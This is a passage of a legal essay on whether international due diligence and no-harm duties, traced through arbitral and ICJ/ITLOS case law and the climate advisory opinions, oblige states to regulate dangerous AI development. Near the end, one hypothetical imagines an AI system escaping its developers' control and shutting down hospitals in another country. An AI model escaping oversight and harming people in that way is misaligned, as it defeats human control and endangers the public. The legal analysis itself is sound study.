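# International Courts and Due Diligence Duties for States That Develop Dangerous AI

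## What a due diligence duty is and which courts could apply it

Due diligence is a standard of care in international law that a state meets by taking the measures reasonably available to it, whatever the outcome. Under the prevention duty, each state must use due diligence to stop activities under its jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm to other states. Judges and arbitrators developed this duty over a century and a half, in disputes about warships, smelter fumes, sea mines and rivers. Lawyers now disagree about whether it also covers the development of artificial intelligence.

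Suppose a company in the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are, trains an AI system that can guide an unskilled person through making a dangerous virus. Someone uses it to make one, and people in other countries die. Does the company's home state owe those countries anything? Did it already owe them something during training? And could a court say so?

A due diligence duty can come from a treaty or from customary international law. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. Customary international law is unwritten and binds states generally. It exists where states follow a practice because they believe that the law requires it, a belief that lawyers call *opinio juris*. Governments send condolences when a foreign president dies, for example, but this is only a habit because they don't believe the law requires it. No treaty written to keep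 dangerous AI from harming other states binds the United States or China, so the argument about AI is mostly about custom. Judges look for custom in what states do and in what they tell courts and the UN. They also rely heavily on earlier judgments and on the drafts of the International Law Commission (ILC), the UN body of jurists that drafts and codifies international law.

The two most relevant courts are the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg. The ICJ is the UN's principal court. It has fifteen judges and can take up almost any question of international law. ITLOS has twenty-one judges and works under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China has joined and the United States has not. It hears disputes about the sea, so a dispute about AI would reach it only if it involved harm to ships or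 the marine environment.

In a contentious case, one state sues another and the judgment binds both. The ICJ can hear such a case only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction, and companies cannot sue or be sued there. An advisory opinion is a court's answer to a legal question from an authorised body, such as the UN General Assembly. The procedure has no defendant, and the opinion carries authority but does not bind states. ITLOS in 2024 and the ICJ in 2025 applied the prevention duty to greenhouse gas emissions in advisory opinions. States can also agree to set up an arbitral tribunal for a single dispute, and such tribunals decided two of the oldest cases on due diligence.

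### A duty to try

A due diligence duty requires a state to work toward a result, but not to guarantee it. Other obligations do require the result. A state that has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, must destroy its stockpile by a deadline and is in breach if any shells are left, however hard it worked. Penelope Ridings, who leads the International Law Commission's current work on due diligence, explains in *Due Diligence in International Law* (2025) that a state must deploy adequate means and "do the utmost" to obtain the result, and that how much this involves depends on the risk, the urgency, the technology of the day and the state's own capabilities.

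If the duty covers AI, a state can meet it and still fail to prevent grave harm. For example, a state might license its developers, make them test whether their models can help build weapons, and send inspectors. If one company forges its test results so well that competent inspectors miss it, and people abroad die, the state has not breached its duty. A state can also breach the duty before anyone dies, for example if its officials read a developer's warning that its next model could help a novice make a virus and ask for no tests or safeguards.

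How far the second example holds is somewhat disputed. In 2007 the ICJ held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place, no matter how little the state did beforehand to prevent it. The safest basis for finding a breach of the prevention duty before any harm occurs is therefore a state's failure to take a specific step that the law requires in advance, such as a risk assessment. The ICJ found a breach of this kind in the 2015 case described below.

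A state must also have been in a position to act. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's institute for disarmament research (UNIDIR), requires that the state has power over the source of the risk and that it knows of the risk or anticipates it. Actual knowledge may not be necessary. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal* (2026), Oyarzábal, a member of the International Law Commission, argued before the Commission that due diligence has always included looking for risks with the vigilance of a good government, and that technological capability raises the level of what a state ought to know. On that reading, the United States and China would find it hard to claim they did not know what their own laboratories were building.

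### From warships to rivers

Britain was neutral in the American Civil War, but the Laird shipyard at Birkenhead built a cruiser for the Confederacy. Charles Francis Adams, the American minister in London, sent the British government evidence of the ship's purpose. Officials deliberated too long, and the ship left in July 1862. It took on its guns in the Azores and, as the *Alabama*, captured and destroyed seventy American merchant vessels, according to an introduction to *The Geneva Award in the "Alabama" Claims (1872)*.

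In the Treaty of Washington of 1871, the two governments agreed to arbitrate and set the rules for the arbitrators to apply. One rule required a neutral government to use due diligence to prevent the fitting out of any ship it had reasonable ground to believe would make war on a state with which it was at peace. The five arbitrators, who now included Adams, found that Britain had taken no effective measures in time despite the American warnings. They held that a neutral government owes care "in exact proportion to the risks" that its failure would create for the belligerents, and that Britain could not excuse itself on the ground that its own statutes gave it too little power to act. They awarded the United States $15.5 million. The British arbitrator, Sir Alexander Cockburn, refused to sign.

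Of the old cases, the *Alabama* is the closest to the AI example, because a private firm built something dangerous, the government had notice, and the state was held responsible for its own failure to intervene. It is a weaker precedent for customary international law than it looks, because the due diligence standard came from the treaty. Britain had insisted that the treaty include a sentence denying that its rules were already law when the ship sailed.

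Max Huber, the Swiss arbitrator who decided a dispute over the island of Palmas in 1928, gave the idea a more general basis. He reasoned that a state's exclusive right to act within its territory comes with a duty to protect the rights of other states there. This is still the usual explanation of why a government should answer to foreigners for what private people do in its territory.

The Trail Smelter case extended the duty to environmental harm. A Canadian company smelted lead and zinc at Trail in British Columbia, a few miles north of the border, and sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged crops and timber in the state of Washington. Canada and the United States set up a tribunal by treaty. In 1938 the tribunal awarded $78,000 for damage since 1932. In 1941 it held that no state has the right to use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes "injury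 by fumes" in another state, where the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. It also imposed detailed emission controls on the smelter to prevent further damage.

Later lawyers often quote the holding without its reference to fumes. UNIDIR, for instance, presents it as a general rule against causing significant injury to another state. The arbitrators wrote more narrowly, and they drew much of their reasoning from United States Supreme Court decisions on pollution between American states, as the treaty allowed. Their rule prohibits an outcome and contains no test of care. The due diligence reading came largely from later writers and courts.

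The ICJ gave the broadest statement of the duty in the first case it decided. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. The Court could not establish who had laid the mines. In 1949 it still held Albania responsible, because Albania watched the strait so closely that nobody could have laid a minefield there without Albania knowing, and because Albania had not warned the approaching ships. The Court said that every state is bound "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" in ways that infringe other states' rights. It added that a state's control over its territory does not by itself prove that the state knows what happens there.

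The French text of the judgment has no equivalent for the word "knowingly", as Ridings (2024) points out in *La diligence due en droit international*, the syllabus that proposed the ILC's present project. A government that never asked what its AI companies were doing would have a stronger defence under the English wording than under the French.

*Corfu Channel*, like the *Alabama*, is about weapons and ships, but the ICJ applied similar reasoning in 1980 to Iran, which had stood by while militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. As Ridings told the European lawyers, states now use the formula when they explain how international law applies to cyberattacks launched from their territory. But they disagree about whether it binds them in cyberspace. According to UNIDIR, a UN expert group recorded it in 2015 only as a voluntary norm, while some governments argue that it is already law.

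The Court returned to pollution in *Pulp Mills*. Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on the River Uruguay, its border with Argentina, and one of them, owned by the Finnish company Botnia, began operating in 2007. Argentina sued under the two countries' treaty on the river. In 2010 the Court held that Uruguay had breached the treaty by authorising the mills before informing the joint river commission and negotiating with Argentina. It did not find that the working mill had polluted the river in breach of the treaty, and it did not order the mill to be dismantled. The Court also held that, under general international law, a state must use all the means at its disposal to keep activities on its territory from causing significant damage to another state's environment. Custom also requires an environmental impact assessment before any industrial activity that may do significant harm across a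 border.

The last of the five cases joined two lawsuits between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. Nicaragua had dredged the San Juan River, which runs along part of their border, and had cut channels through land that turned out to be Costa Rican. Costa Rica had built a road of about 160 kilometres, much of it on the riverbank, without first assessing how the work might affect the river, which belongs to Nicaragua. Costa Rica argued that an emergency excused it from the assessment. In December 2015 the Court rejected that argument and held that Costa Rica had breached its duty to assess, because such a large project so close to the river carried a risk of significant harm. The Court found this breach even though Nicaragua failed to prove that the road had caused significant harm. The road had added at most about two per cent to the river's sediment. The Court also held that Nicaragua had no duty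 to assess its dredging, because the dredging carried no risk of significant harm to Costa Rica.

The 2015 judgment also requires a state to make a preliminary check for a risk of significant transboundary harm. If it finds one, it must carry out a full assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, it must notify the other state and consult it in good faith, where that is needed to decide on preventive measures. The Court said the duty to assess covers any proposed activity that may have a significant adverse impact across a border, not only industrial plants.

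A lawyer who wants to apply the prevention duty to AI would want both broad language and concrete requirements, but these come from different lines of cases. The *Alabama* award and *Corfu Channel*, which have nothing to do with the environment, contain the broadest language about what a state must not let people do from its territory. *Trail Smelter*, *Pulp Mills* and the Costa Rican road case all concern physical damage to air, land or water, and the last two provide the concrete requirements to assess beforehand, notify and consult.

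In *Pulp Mills*, the Court traced the environmental rule to the due diligence required of a state in its territory, and it quoted the *Corfu Channel* formula as the source. Ridings infers that due diligence cannot be limited to environmental harm. That seems right, since the *Corfu Channel* rule came from a case about mines. But the rules courts later developed for rivers and factories may not all apply outside environmental law, and Oyarzábal warned the ILC against carrying environmental practice into general law without first checking which parts apply there.

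### The 2001 articles on prevention

The most detailed text on the duty is the *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, nineteen draft articles that the ILC finished in 2001. Their drafting history explains part of the present argument. Robert Quentin-Baxter, the Commission's first rapporteur on the subject, meant the work to cover all activities within a state's territory that cause loss or injury abroad. As Ridings recounts, the Commission confined it to the physical environment, and in 1997 it separated prevention from the question of who pays when it fails.

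The articles deal with activities that are lawful in themselves but risky for neighbouring states. Under Article 3, the core provision, the state of origin must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant transboundary harm, or at any event to minimise the risk of it. The commentary explains that this duty requires best efforts and does not guarantee that no harm will occur. The definition of risk ranges from a high probability of significant harm to a low probability of disastrous harm. People who worry about advanced AI usually have the second kind of risk in mind.

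The remaining articles set out a procedure for meeting the duty. Nobody may carry out a hazardous activity without the state's prior authorisation, and the state must base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm. If the assessment points to a risk, the state notifies the states likely to be affected and waits up to six months for their reply before deciding. The states then consult and look for a fair balance of interests. If the talks fail, the state of origin may still go ahead, provided that it takes the other states' interests into account. It may also withhold information vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, though it must still cooperate in good faith and share what it can. Both exceptions would matter a great deal for AI, because a government may treat a model's capabilities as a military secret and the developer may treat its methods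 as a commercial one.

The General Assembly commended the articles to governments in 2007 but has never turned them into a treaty. They are not binding in themselves, and a court can use them only so far as they reflect customary international law. Article 3 is close to what the ICJ has since said in its judgments, but the six-month waiting period has no comparable support. The articles also cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", and opponents of a duty for AI rely on that limit.

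### The Commission's unfinished work

The ILC is now studying due diligence as a topic of its own, no longer limited to the environment. It placed the topic on its long-term list in 2024, moved it to its active programme in May 2025 and appointed Ridings as special rapporteur, who writes the reports that the other members work from. Ridings's 2024 syllabus lists the development of artificial intelligence, space law and global health among the new fields in which due diligence is relevant. The syllabus is one jurist's project proposal and does not bind states, but it shows that Ridings initially saw AI as part of the topic.

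Ridings's first report is dated 4 March 2026. In it, Ridings surveys the material since the nineteenth century and poses more questions than she answers. She introduced the report in Geneva on 29 June, and the members debated it until 7 July, according to the International Law Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026). The bulletin doesn't mention the members sending any draft provisions on due diligence to the Commission's drafting committee, though they sent it ten draft articles on piracy at the same session.

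Before it can draft much, the Commission has to settle whether due diligence is a duty in its own right or only a measure of how well a state performs some other duty. Ridings addressed this in a lecture at the University of Cambridge (2026), asking whether the ICJ's climate opinion had opened the door to a general customary obligation not to harm the rights and interests of other states. If it had, someone arguing for a duty on AI would only need to show that AI threatens those rights and interests. If due diligence is merely a standard, they would first have to find another rule to apply it to, and the best-established candidate is the rule on environmental harm.

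Oyarzábal proposed a middle way in the July debate. He would separate the no-harm rule from the prevention duty, which many lawyers treat as the same thing. The no-harm rule would be the broad foundation, the prevention principle would elaborate it for the environment, and due diligence would be the test of compliance. This makes the terms clearer, but AI would then be covered only by the broad no-harm rule and not by the more detailed rules on prevention. Oyarzábal also reminded the members that the International Law Association, a private body of scholars and practitioners, had set up a study group on due diligence and abandoned it because it lacked a method that worked across fields.

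Commentators disagree even about how much the climate opinion has clarified. Ridings, in a report quoted in Papadaki's *In a general manner* (2026), credits the courts with clarifying which factors decide whether a state has been diligent. Papadaki, a lecturer at the University of Glasgow, replies that the passage does not yet identify those factors.

The General Assembly's legal committee began its yearly debate on the work of the International Law Commission on 26 October 2026. The Commission's members face election in 2027, so a partly different group may have to finish the project. If a court had to rule on AI in the next year or two, it would probably have to do so without the Commission's answer.

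## What the climate opinions of 2024 and 2025 decided

The fullest recent statements of the prevention duty are two advisory opinions on climate change, one from ITLOS on 21 May 2024 and one from the ICJ on 23 July 2025. Applying them to AI requires separating the judges' general reasoning about prevention from the parts that depend on facts about greenhouse gases. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights also advised on climate change in July 2025, and a request to an African court was still pending in August 2026, according to a textbook supplement by the environmental institute IGSD (2026).

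### How ITLOS arrived at a "stringent" standard

The Commission of Small Island States on Climate Change and International Law, which Antigua and Barbuda and Tuvalu founded by treaty in 2021, requested the ITLOS opinion. It asked what the parties to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea must do to keep greenhouse gas emissions from polluting the sea, and to protect the sea from climate change more generally. The Tribunal addressed only these duties, not what a state owes after it breaches one (para 148), as EJIL: Talk!'s *"Stringent Due Diligence", Duties of Cooperation and Assistance to Climate Vulnerable States* points out.

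The Convention dates from 1982 and has no article on greenhouse gases, so the Tribunal began with Article 1, which defines pollution as people directly or indirectly introducing substances or energy into the sea with harmful results. It held that greenhouse gas emissions meet this definition (paras 161 to 179). Some of the carbon dioxide people emit dissolves in seawater and makes it more acidic, and the heat the gases trap warms the water.

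Once emissions counted as pollution, Article 194(1) required states to take all measures necessary to prevent, reduce and control marine pollution, using the best practicable means at their disposal and in accordance with their capabilities. The Tribunal read this as a due diligence duty. States do not have to end the pollution immediately (para 199), but they may not decide for themselves which measures are necessary. According to the Tribunal's own summary, the necessary measures must be determined objectively, based on factors such as the best available science and the 2015 Paris Agreement's goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

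The Tribunal held that the level of diligence required depends on scientific and technological information, international rules, the risk of harm and the urgency (para 239). To assess the risk, it considered the probability and severity of harm together. Emissions carry a high risk of serious and irreversible harm to the sea, so the standard is "stringent" (paras 241 and 243), although states with greater capabilities must do more. The Tribunal also rejected the view that due diligence depends largely on a state's discretion, and said it can be "highly demanding" (para 257), as Verfassungsblog's *Doing the Utmost* (2025) notes.

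Article 192 of the Convention is broader. It obliges states to protect and preserve the marine environment, and the campaign group ClientEarth quotes the Tribunal's view that this covers "any type of harm or threat" to that environment (para 385). The harm must still be to the sea, so on this reading Article 192 might cover an AI system that caused a large oil spill but would not cover one that helped someone make a virus.

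The Tribunal was interpreting a treaty, so its opinion directly concerns the Convention's 170 parties, which include China but not the United States. A claim against the United States would have to rest on customary international law, which the ICJ, not the Tribunal, addressed in detail.

### What the General Assembly asked the ICJ

The UN General Assembly requested an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice on 29 March 2023, after a campaign started by Pacific law students. It adopted the resolution without a vote, and 132 states co-sponsored it. The Assembly asked what international law obliges states to do to protect "the climate system and other parts of the environment" from greenhouse gas emissions, and what legal consequences follow for states that have caused significant harm to the climate system or the environment. It asked the Court to have particular regard to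 a list of treaties and principles, including "the duty of due diligence".

*Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (United Nations, 2025) draws duties from the climate treaties, the law of the sea, human rights law and custom. One participant had warned that the Court would be legislating if it answered the question. The Court replied that it only states existing law, though this requires it to specify the law's scope and sometimes note its general trend (para 48).

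The judges were unanimous on every point of the formal answer. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), this was only the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in the Court's history. Eleven judges also wrote separately, alone or jointly. Papadaki reports that Judge Yusuf objected to how the Court handled the second question. The Court had said that states especially vulnerable to climate change are in principle entitled to the same remedies as any other injured state (para 109), and Yusuf thought it had gone beyond interpreting the Assembly's question. His objection concerns remedies and does not affect the scope of the prevention duty.

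### From neighbouring states to the climate system

The states and organisations before the ICJ generally agreed that customary law obliges a state to prevent significant harm to the environment (para 132). Most said this duty covers climate change, citing the general nature of the no-harm principle in *Corfu Channel*. Others said it covers only direct harm across a border, as when a mill pollutes a shared river, and not climate change, which is cumulative and global (para 133).

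The Court sided with the majority in a single paragraph. Its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons had described a general obligation on states to keep the activities they control from harming the environment in other states and in "areas beyond national control". The Court concluded from this that the duty is "not confined to instances of direct cross-border harm" and that it protects the climate system (para 134). Völkerrechtsblog points out that the Court's earlier judgments on the rule all came from disputes about transboundary effects. The extension therefore rests mainly on one sentence from the 1996 opinion, and that sentence was about the environment.

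No single country causes climate change, but the Court held that a risk of significant harm can come from the combined effect of many acts by different states and private actors, even if one state's share is hard to identify (para 276). States must therefore assess the cumulative effects of what they do and allow. Whether one state's breach caused another's loss is a separate question, which matters when the injured state claims reparation (para 433).

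All this extended the duty to cover harm in more places, but not more kinds of harm. Throughout, the Court applied a duty to protect the environment, and its formal answer uses the same word. But when it traced the history of the duty, the Court quoted the *Corfu Channel* formula, which is not limited to the environment (para 272). In summarising the participants' arguments, it also described the no-harm principle as the one "from which the Court derived" the environmental rule (para 133). This fits Ridings's inference that due diligence is not limited to environmental harm, but the Court was not asked what else the broader principle covers and did not say.

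The Court recognised a second customary duty, to co-operate in protecting the environment (para 140). It linked this duty to prevention, because uncoordinated efforts by individual states may achieve little (para 141). States do not have to conclude treaties, but they must make good-faith efforts to reach appropriate forms of collective action (para 304).

### Due diligence and how much of it

The Court confirmed that the duty to prevent harm does not require success (para 135), and it consistently called due diligence a standard of conduct. Its list of the law most relevant to the General Assembly's question includes the duties to prevent harm and to co-operate, but not a duty of due diligence (para 172). According to Verfassungsblog, several participants had argued that due diligence was a norm in its own right, encouraged by the wording of the Assembly's request. The ILC has yet to settle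 this question, but the Court's approach suggests that due diligence is only a standard, so a claimant could not rely solely on a state's carelessness about AI.

The standard demands more as the probability and seriousness of the possible harm increase (para 275). It becomes more demanding where generally recognised evidence shows that significant harm is highly probable (para 283), and may become more demanding as knowledge improves (para 284). What is reasonable ultimately depends on each state's circumstances, but the Court held that it can set a general standard for a given type of risk (para 137). It set a "stringent" standard for climate change because the risk is "indisputably established", affects every state and is urgent (paras 137 and 138).

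This sliding scale is not specific to climate, but climate change was an easy case for it because the harm was both highly probable and very serious. The Court did not have to say how much diligence a state owes when there is a small chance of an enormous disaster, which is how many people see the danger from advanced AI. The ILC's 2001 articles treat such a chance as a risk that a state must address, but they do not specify whether a court should apply a stringent standard to it.

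The Court also set out what to look for when judging a state's conduct:

- **Regulation.** The state needs laws, administrative procedures and enforcement, and must be vigilant in making them work (para 281).
- **Information.** It must actively seek the scientific information it needs to assess the probability and seriousness of harm. A state that lacks the capacity to obtain and use such information may have an excuse (para 283).
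- **Technology.** It should use readily available technology to address a risk, and use it cautiously if the technology creates risks of its own. Cost is relevant (para 286).
- **International standards.** Treaties and custom count, and so may non-binding norms and recommended technical practices (para 287).
- **Capabilities.** The Court expects more of states that can do more, and expects still more as they develop. Limited means do not justify undue delay or a general exemption (paras 290 to 292).
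- **Assessment and consultation.** The duties to assess, notify and consult from the river cases apply here too (paras 295 to 299). A state may use general procedures for many emissions, but it must assess particularly significant projects individually (para 298).

A court would judge these matters objectively (para 300). A government's sincere belief that it had done enough would not settle the question.

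The precautionary approach is part of the same standard. The Court relied on the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage (para 293). It also adopted the view of the ITLOS seabed disputes chamber, in a 2011 opinion on deep seabed activities, that precaution is an "integral part" of due diligence. A state that disregards "plausible indications of potential risks" does not meet that duty (para 294).

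Precaution mattered little in the climate opinion because the judges regarded the main science as settled. It would matter much more for AI. Suppose a developer's tests suggest that its next model could help a novice make a virus, but the experts reviewing the tests disagree with one another. On the Court's reasoning, a government that already owed a prevention duty could not ignore the tests until the experts agreed. But the Court classed precaution among the principles that guide the interpretation of other rules (para 161). A plausible risk can raise the level of care that a duty requires, but the Court did not say that such a risk creates a duty where none exists.

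### Private companies and existing treaties

The ICJ said that due diligence includes regulating private actors, in reply to participants who argued that a state is not answerable for private companies' emissions. The state is responsible for its own failure to regulate, so the company's conduct need not be attributed to it (para 428). The rules must cover both public and private operators, and the state must monitor compliance and enforce them effectively (para 282). ITLOS had likewise said that due diligence is "particularly relevant" where private persons carry out most of the activities in question (para 236). The ICJ also said that a state may commit a breach through its own decisions, such as granting exploration licences or subsidising fossil fuels (para 427).

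This reasoning is not specific to emissions. If the prevention duty covers AI at all, the United States could not defeat a claim just by pointing out that a private company trained the model.

Some participants argued that the climate treaties were careful compromises that had displaced any more general rules. They relied on the maxim *lex specialis*, by which a specific rule can take precedence over a general one. The Court rejected the argument because it found no actual inconsistency between the treaties and the general rules, and no discernible intention to displace those rules (paras 168 to 171). Treaty and customary duties therefore both apply, and each helps to interpret the other.

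Under the Paris Agreement, for example, each party chooses its own climate pledge, and some participants argued that each party could decide what its pledge contained. But the Agreement says that a pledge will reflect the party's "highest possible ambition", and the Court read those words together with the Agreement's purpose and the customary prevention duty. It concluded that a party must do its utmost, and that the pledges taken together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C (paras 242 to 246). The party must then make its best efforts to carry out its pledge, but it does not guarantee success (para 253).

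The treaties also help show what custom requires. The Court said that a state which complies with the climate treaties fully and in good faith probably also complies in substance with its customary duties. But treaty compliance does not automatically satisfy custom, because the two sets of obligations are independent and do not necessarily overlap (para 314). A state outside the treaties may be able to meet its customary duties by co-operating in an equivalent way. If it does not co-operate, it bears the full burden of showing that its policies comply (para 315). ASIL's *The ICJ's Opinion on Climate Change* notes that these customary duties bind former parties to the Paris Agreement, including the United States.

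Leaving an AI treaty, or never joining one, would not release a state from whatever customary international law already requires. Joining one might not either. If the United States and China agreed on a few weak testing rules, those rules would not displace a customary duty unless they contradicted it or the two governments intended them to replace it.

### Where the two courts differ

The ICJ is not bound by ITLOS's reading of the Convention, but it said it should give that reading "great weight" (para 338) and adopted most of it. The two courts differed mainly in the law they applied. ITLOS had a treaty that required "all measures necessary" against pollution, and it derived the due diligence standard from those words and the danger to the sea. The ICJ had no such text for customary law, so it relied on the character of the climate risk and cited ITLOS's opinion in support (para 138). No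 such treaty exists for AI, so a court asked about AI would probably have to reason as the ICJ did.

ITLOS held that complying with the Paris Agreement does not automatically satisfy a state's obligations under the Convention on the Law of the Sea (para 223), and the ICJ held the same for obligations under custom. Only the ICJ added that full compliance is evidence of diligence, which gives states that keep their treaty commitments a better defence.

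ITLOS used the word "stringent" in its formal answer, but the ICJ used it only in its reasoning. The ICJ's formal answer on customary law refers to "due diligence" and "all means at their disposal", so the judges' unanimous vote did not cover the stringent standard as such.

Unlike ITLOS, the ICJ also addressed the consequences of a breach. A state that fails to exercise due diligence commits a wrongful act even if nobody has yet proved that it caused a particular loss (paras 409 and 433). It may have to end the breach, promise not to repeat it and repair the damage (para 457). The Court also held that states owe their climate duties to all other states, not only to those they injure (para 440).

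### What was special about climate

The judges could rely on science that governments had already accepted. Their main source was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which was founded in 1988 and has 195 member countries. It reviews thousands of scientific papers for each assessment, and government representatives approve each summary for policymakers line by line (para 60). The participants in the case agreed that the IPCC's reports were the best available science (para 74). States that had approved the findings could hardly dispute them before the Court, and without those findings the Court could not easily have called the risk "indisputably established".

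Governments had also written a great deal of law on the subject. The UN climate convention of 1992 has 198 parties and the Paris Agreement has 195. Together with later decisions by their parties, these treaties gave the judges a temperature limit, a timetable and a system of national pledges. The Court could say that pledges must together be enough to meet the 1.5°C limit because states had already agreed on that number. The Court also noted that scientists can calculate each country's total contribution to emissions, past and present (para 429). No comparable figure exists for each country's share of the world's risk from AI.

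More than half a century of practice supported the treaties. The Court began its account with a 1968 General Assembly resolution on damage to the human environment, and continued through the 1972 Stockholm conference and a 1988 resolution that called climate change a "common concern of mankind" (paras 51 to 58). It said that decisions of the treaty conferences may themselves be evidence of state practice and *opinio juris*, depending on the decision (para 288).

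The Court needed the IPCC to justify a stringent standard and the treaties to specify what that standard required in practice. But it used neither when it held that states must regulate private companies and must not ignore plausible signs of danger. Another court could apply those two holdings to AI without an equivalent of the IPCC or the Paris Agreement, if it first found that the prevention duty covers the kind of harm that AI might cause.

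## The case that the duty to prevent harm already covers AI

Some international lawyers think that states already owe each other a duty of care over AI, and that nobody has to wait for a treaty. In its strongest form, their argument has four steps:

1. The prevention duty is general. It protects other states from significant harm of any kind, including harm to people and property.
2. The duty follows the risk and not the technology. A state owes it whether the danger comes from a smelter, a minefield or a computer program.
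3. AI development on a state's territory can cause significant harm abroad.
4. The state must therefore use due diligence over that development, so far as it knows of the danger or ought to know.

On this view, a treaty could still be useful because it could spell out which tests and safeguards amount to due diligence. But states would have a duty to prevent harm even without one.

The argument depends most on its first step, that the prevention duty covers more than the environment. If it protects only the environment, a state with careless AI laboratories does not breach it when someone uses one of their models to start an epidemic. On the other steps, few lawyers deny that international law applies to new technologies, and whether AI can harm people abroad is a question of fact. The ICJ has also settled much of the last step by holding that due diligence includes regulating private companies.

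### Whether the duty is general

The best evidence for a general duty is that the environmental rule grew out of older cases about a warship and a minefield. *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?* (Sulyok, 2025) explains the rule as one application of an old maxim that people should use their property without injuring others. The paper relies on *Corfu Channel*, the minefield case, to show that the maxim reaches beyond the environment.

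In paragraphs 135 to 138 of the climate opinion, the Court explained how much care a state owes once it has a duty to protect the environment. *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations*, a commentary from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, says the Court embraced the general nature of due diligence in those paragraphs. That goes slightly too far, because the same standard of care can apply in many fields even if each duty that uses it is narrow.

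The ILC's 2001 articles are an obstacle to this argument because they cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. Coco and de Souza Dias (2021), in *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, reply that the Commission chose this limit for convenience, quoting its explanation that it wanted "to bring this topic within a manageable scope". If so, the limit is weak evidence of what customary law covers, since a drafting body can narrow its own project without narrowing the law. They also note that the Commission's examples of harm include effects on human health, industry and property.

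An engineered virus that kills people does physical harm on any definition. Disinformation, stolen data and frozen bank accounts are harder cases. *'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias 2024), a chapter on AI by the same two lawyers, argues that practice already recognises some non-physical harm. It cites revenue that a state loses when a boundary is drawn, anxiety about possible nuclear damage, and the cost of relocating a population. These examples are weak evidence, because the first comes from a separate opinion by a single judge and the second is a fear of physical harm.

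The chapter also cites a 1936 convention on broadcasting, whose parties must make sure that transmissions from their territory do not incite war. The convention shows that states can accept a duty to prevent harm spread through information, though it might equally show that they thought they needed a treaty to create that duty.

### A patchwork of duties

Coco and de Souza Dias argued in a 2021 article that general rules of international law apply to every kind of activity unless states make an exception, and they found no exception for cyberspace. More of the governments they quoted agreed with them than disagreed. At the time, governments and scholars were debating whether states had accepted a special rule of "cyber due diligence". Coco and de Souza Dias thought this was the wrong question because it implied that states would have no duties online without such a rule.

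They described a "patchwork" of four sets of existing duties rather than a single cyber rule. Two come from general customary international law, and they call these the *Corfu Channel* principle and the no-harm principle. The other two come from human rights law, which raises separate questions, and from the law of armed conflict.

The *Corfu Channel* principle applies only if an act infringes another state's rights and the state it came from knew about it or had reason to know. The harm does not have to be physical or reach any set level of seriousness. Coco and de Souza Dias think a state must have the basic government machinery to find out about such acts, but does not have to go looking for them.

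The no-harm principle applies to significant harm across a border, whether or not the harm infringes any rights. It also requires more vigilance, because a state must keep up with scientific and technological developments that might reveal a risk.

These two duties suit different AI disasters. If a criminal group in the United States uses a model to shut down hospitals in Kenya, the *Corfu Channel* principle fits well because the attack interferes with Kenya's control of its own health services. Now suppose an AI system escapes its developers' control and does the same damage without anyone intending it. This is less naturally called an act contrary to Kenya's rights, so the no-harm principle, which also covers accidents, fits better. The no-harm principle is also the better basis if the system came from a government laboratory, since Coco and de Souza Dias think the *Corfu Channel* principle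 covers only what third parties do.

The argument that general rules apply by default supports the *Corfu Channel* duty more than the no-harm principle, because a general rule applies by default only to matters within its scope. The *Corfu Channel* formula is not limited to particular subjects, so a government that wants to exclude AI from it has to explain why. But the scope of the no-harm principle is itself disputed, and a presumption that general rules apply cannot establish whether this rule is general enough to cover AI.

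Coco and de Souza Dias also place the moment of breach very late. On their account, a state breaches the *Corfu Channel* principle only when the harmful act happens, and the no-harm principle only when harm has occurred and the state has then failed to compensate the victim. A government could therefore let a company train a model that helps novices make viruses, require no safeguards, and break neither rule until people abroad had died. The ICJ's climate opinion is hard to reconcile with this, because the Court treated a failure to exercise due diligence as wrongful even before anyone proves a particular loss. Their paper predates that opinion, which strengthens their case that the duty covers AI.

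### Extending the patchwork to AI

Coco and Dias wrote their AI chapter in July 2021 for a handbook on warfare, when nearly all AI systems performed a single narrow task. They argue that states must take care over the design and development of AI as well as its use. A state might breach the no-harm principle, for example, if a test of AI-powered robots on its territory caused significant harm in another state. For autonomous weapons and for AI that controls nuclear facilities, they think even the slightest chance of malfunction calls for the utmost care.

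Coco and Dias's most useful argument is that, because everyone knows AI is unpredictable, a government can't excuse itself by saying that nobody could have foreseen what a system did. Researchers have documented that AI systems fail in situations their training did not cover, so a state that allows their use in such situations should know that harm may follow. Coco and Dias give the example of a state that lets companies use facial recognition on ethnic groups abroad whose faces the software was not trained to recognise.

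This works well for facial recognition, which has a definite purpose and set of training data, but less well for a general-purpose model that people use for almost everything. If general unpredictability were enough, every government would be on notice of every possible harm, and the requirement of knowledge would mean nothing. A developer's report that its new model can guide a novice through making a virus is much better evidence of knowledge, because it identifies the danger.

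For military AI, the law of armed conflict adds duties that do not depend on the no-harm principle. Every state has joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions and must ensure respect for them, even in peacetime. Coco and Dias take this to require care from any state that develops, buys or sells AI for possible use in war. A 1977 protocol also requires a legal review of new weapons. The United States has not joined the protocol, but many lawyers think customary law requires the review anyway. These duties would do little about a civilian chatbot that helped someone make a virus in peacetime.

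### How AI development can harm other countries

In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ held that the rules on the use of force and the law of armed conflict apply to all weapons, whatever the technology. An article in the online journal Just Security argues more broadly that most international rules are flexible enough to cover new inventions, and calls this "evolutionary interpretation". In 2019 the states party to a UN convention on conventional weapons affirmed that the law of armed conflict applies fully to autonomous weapons.

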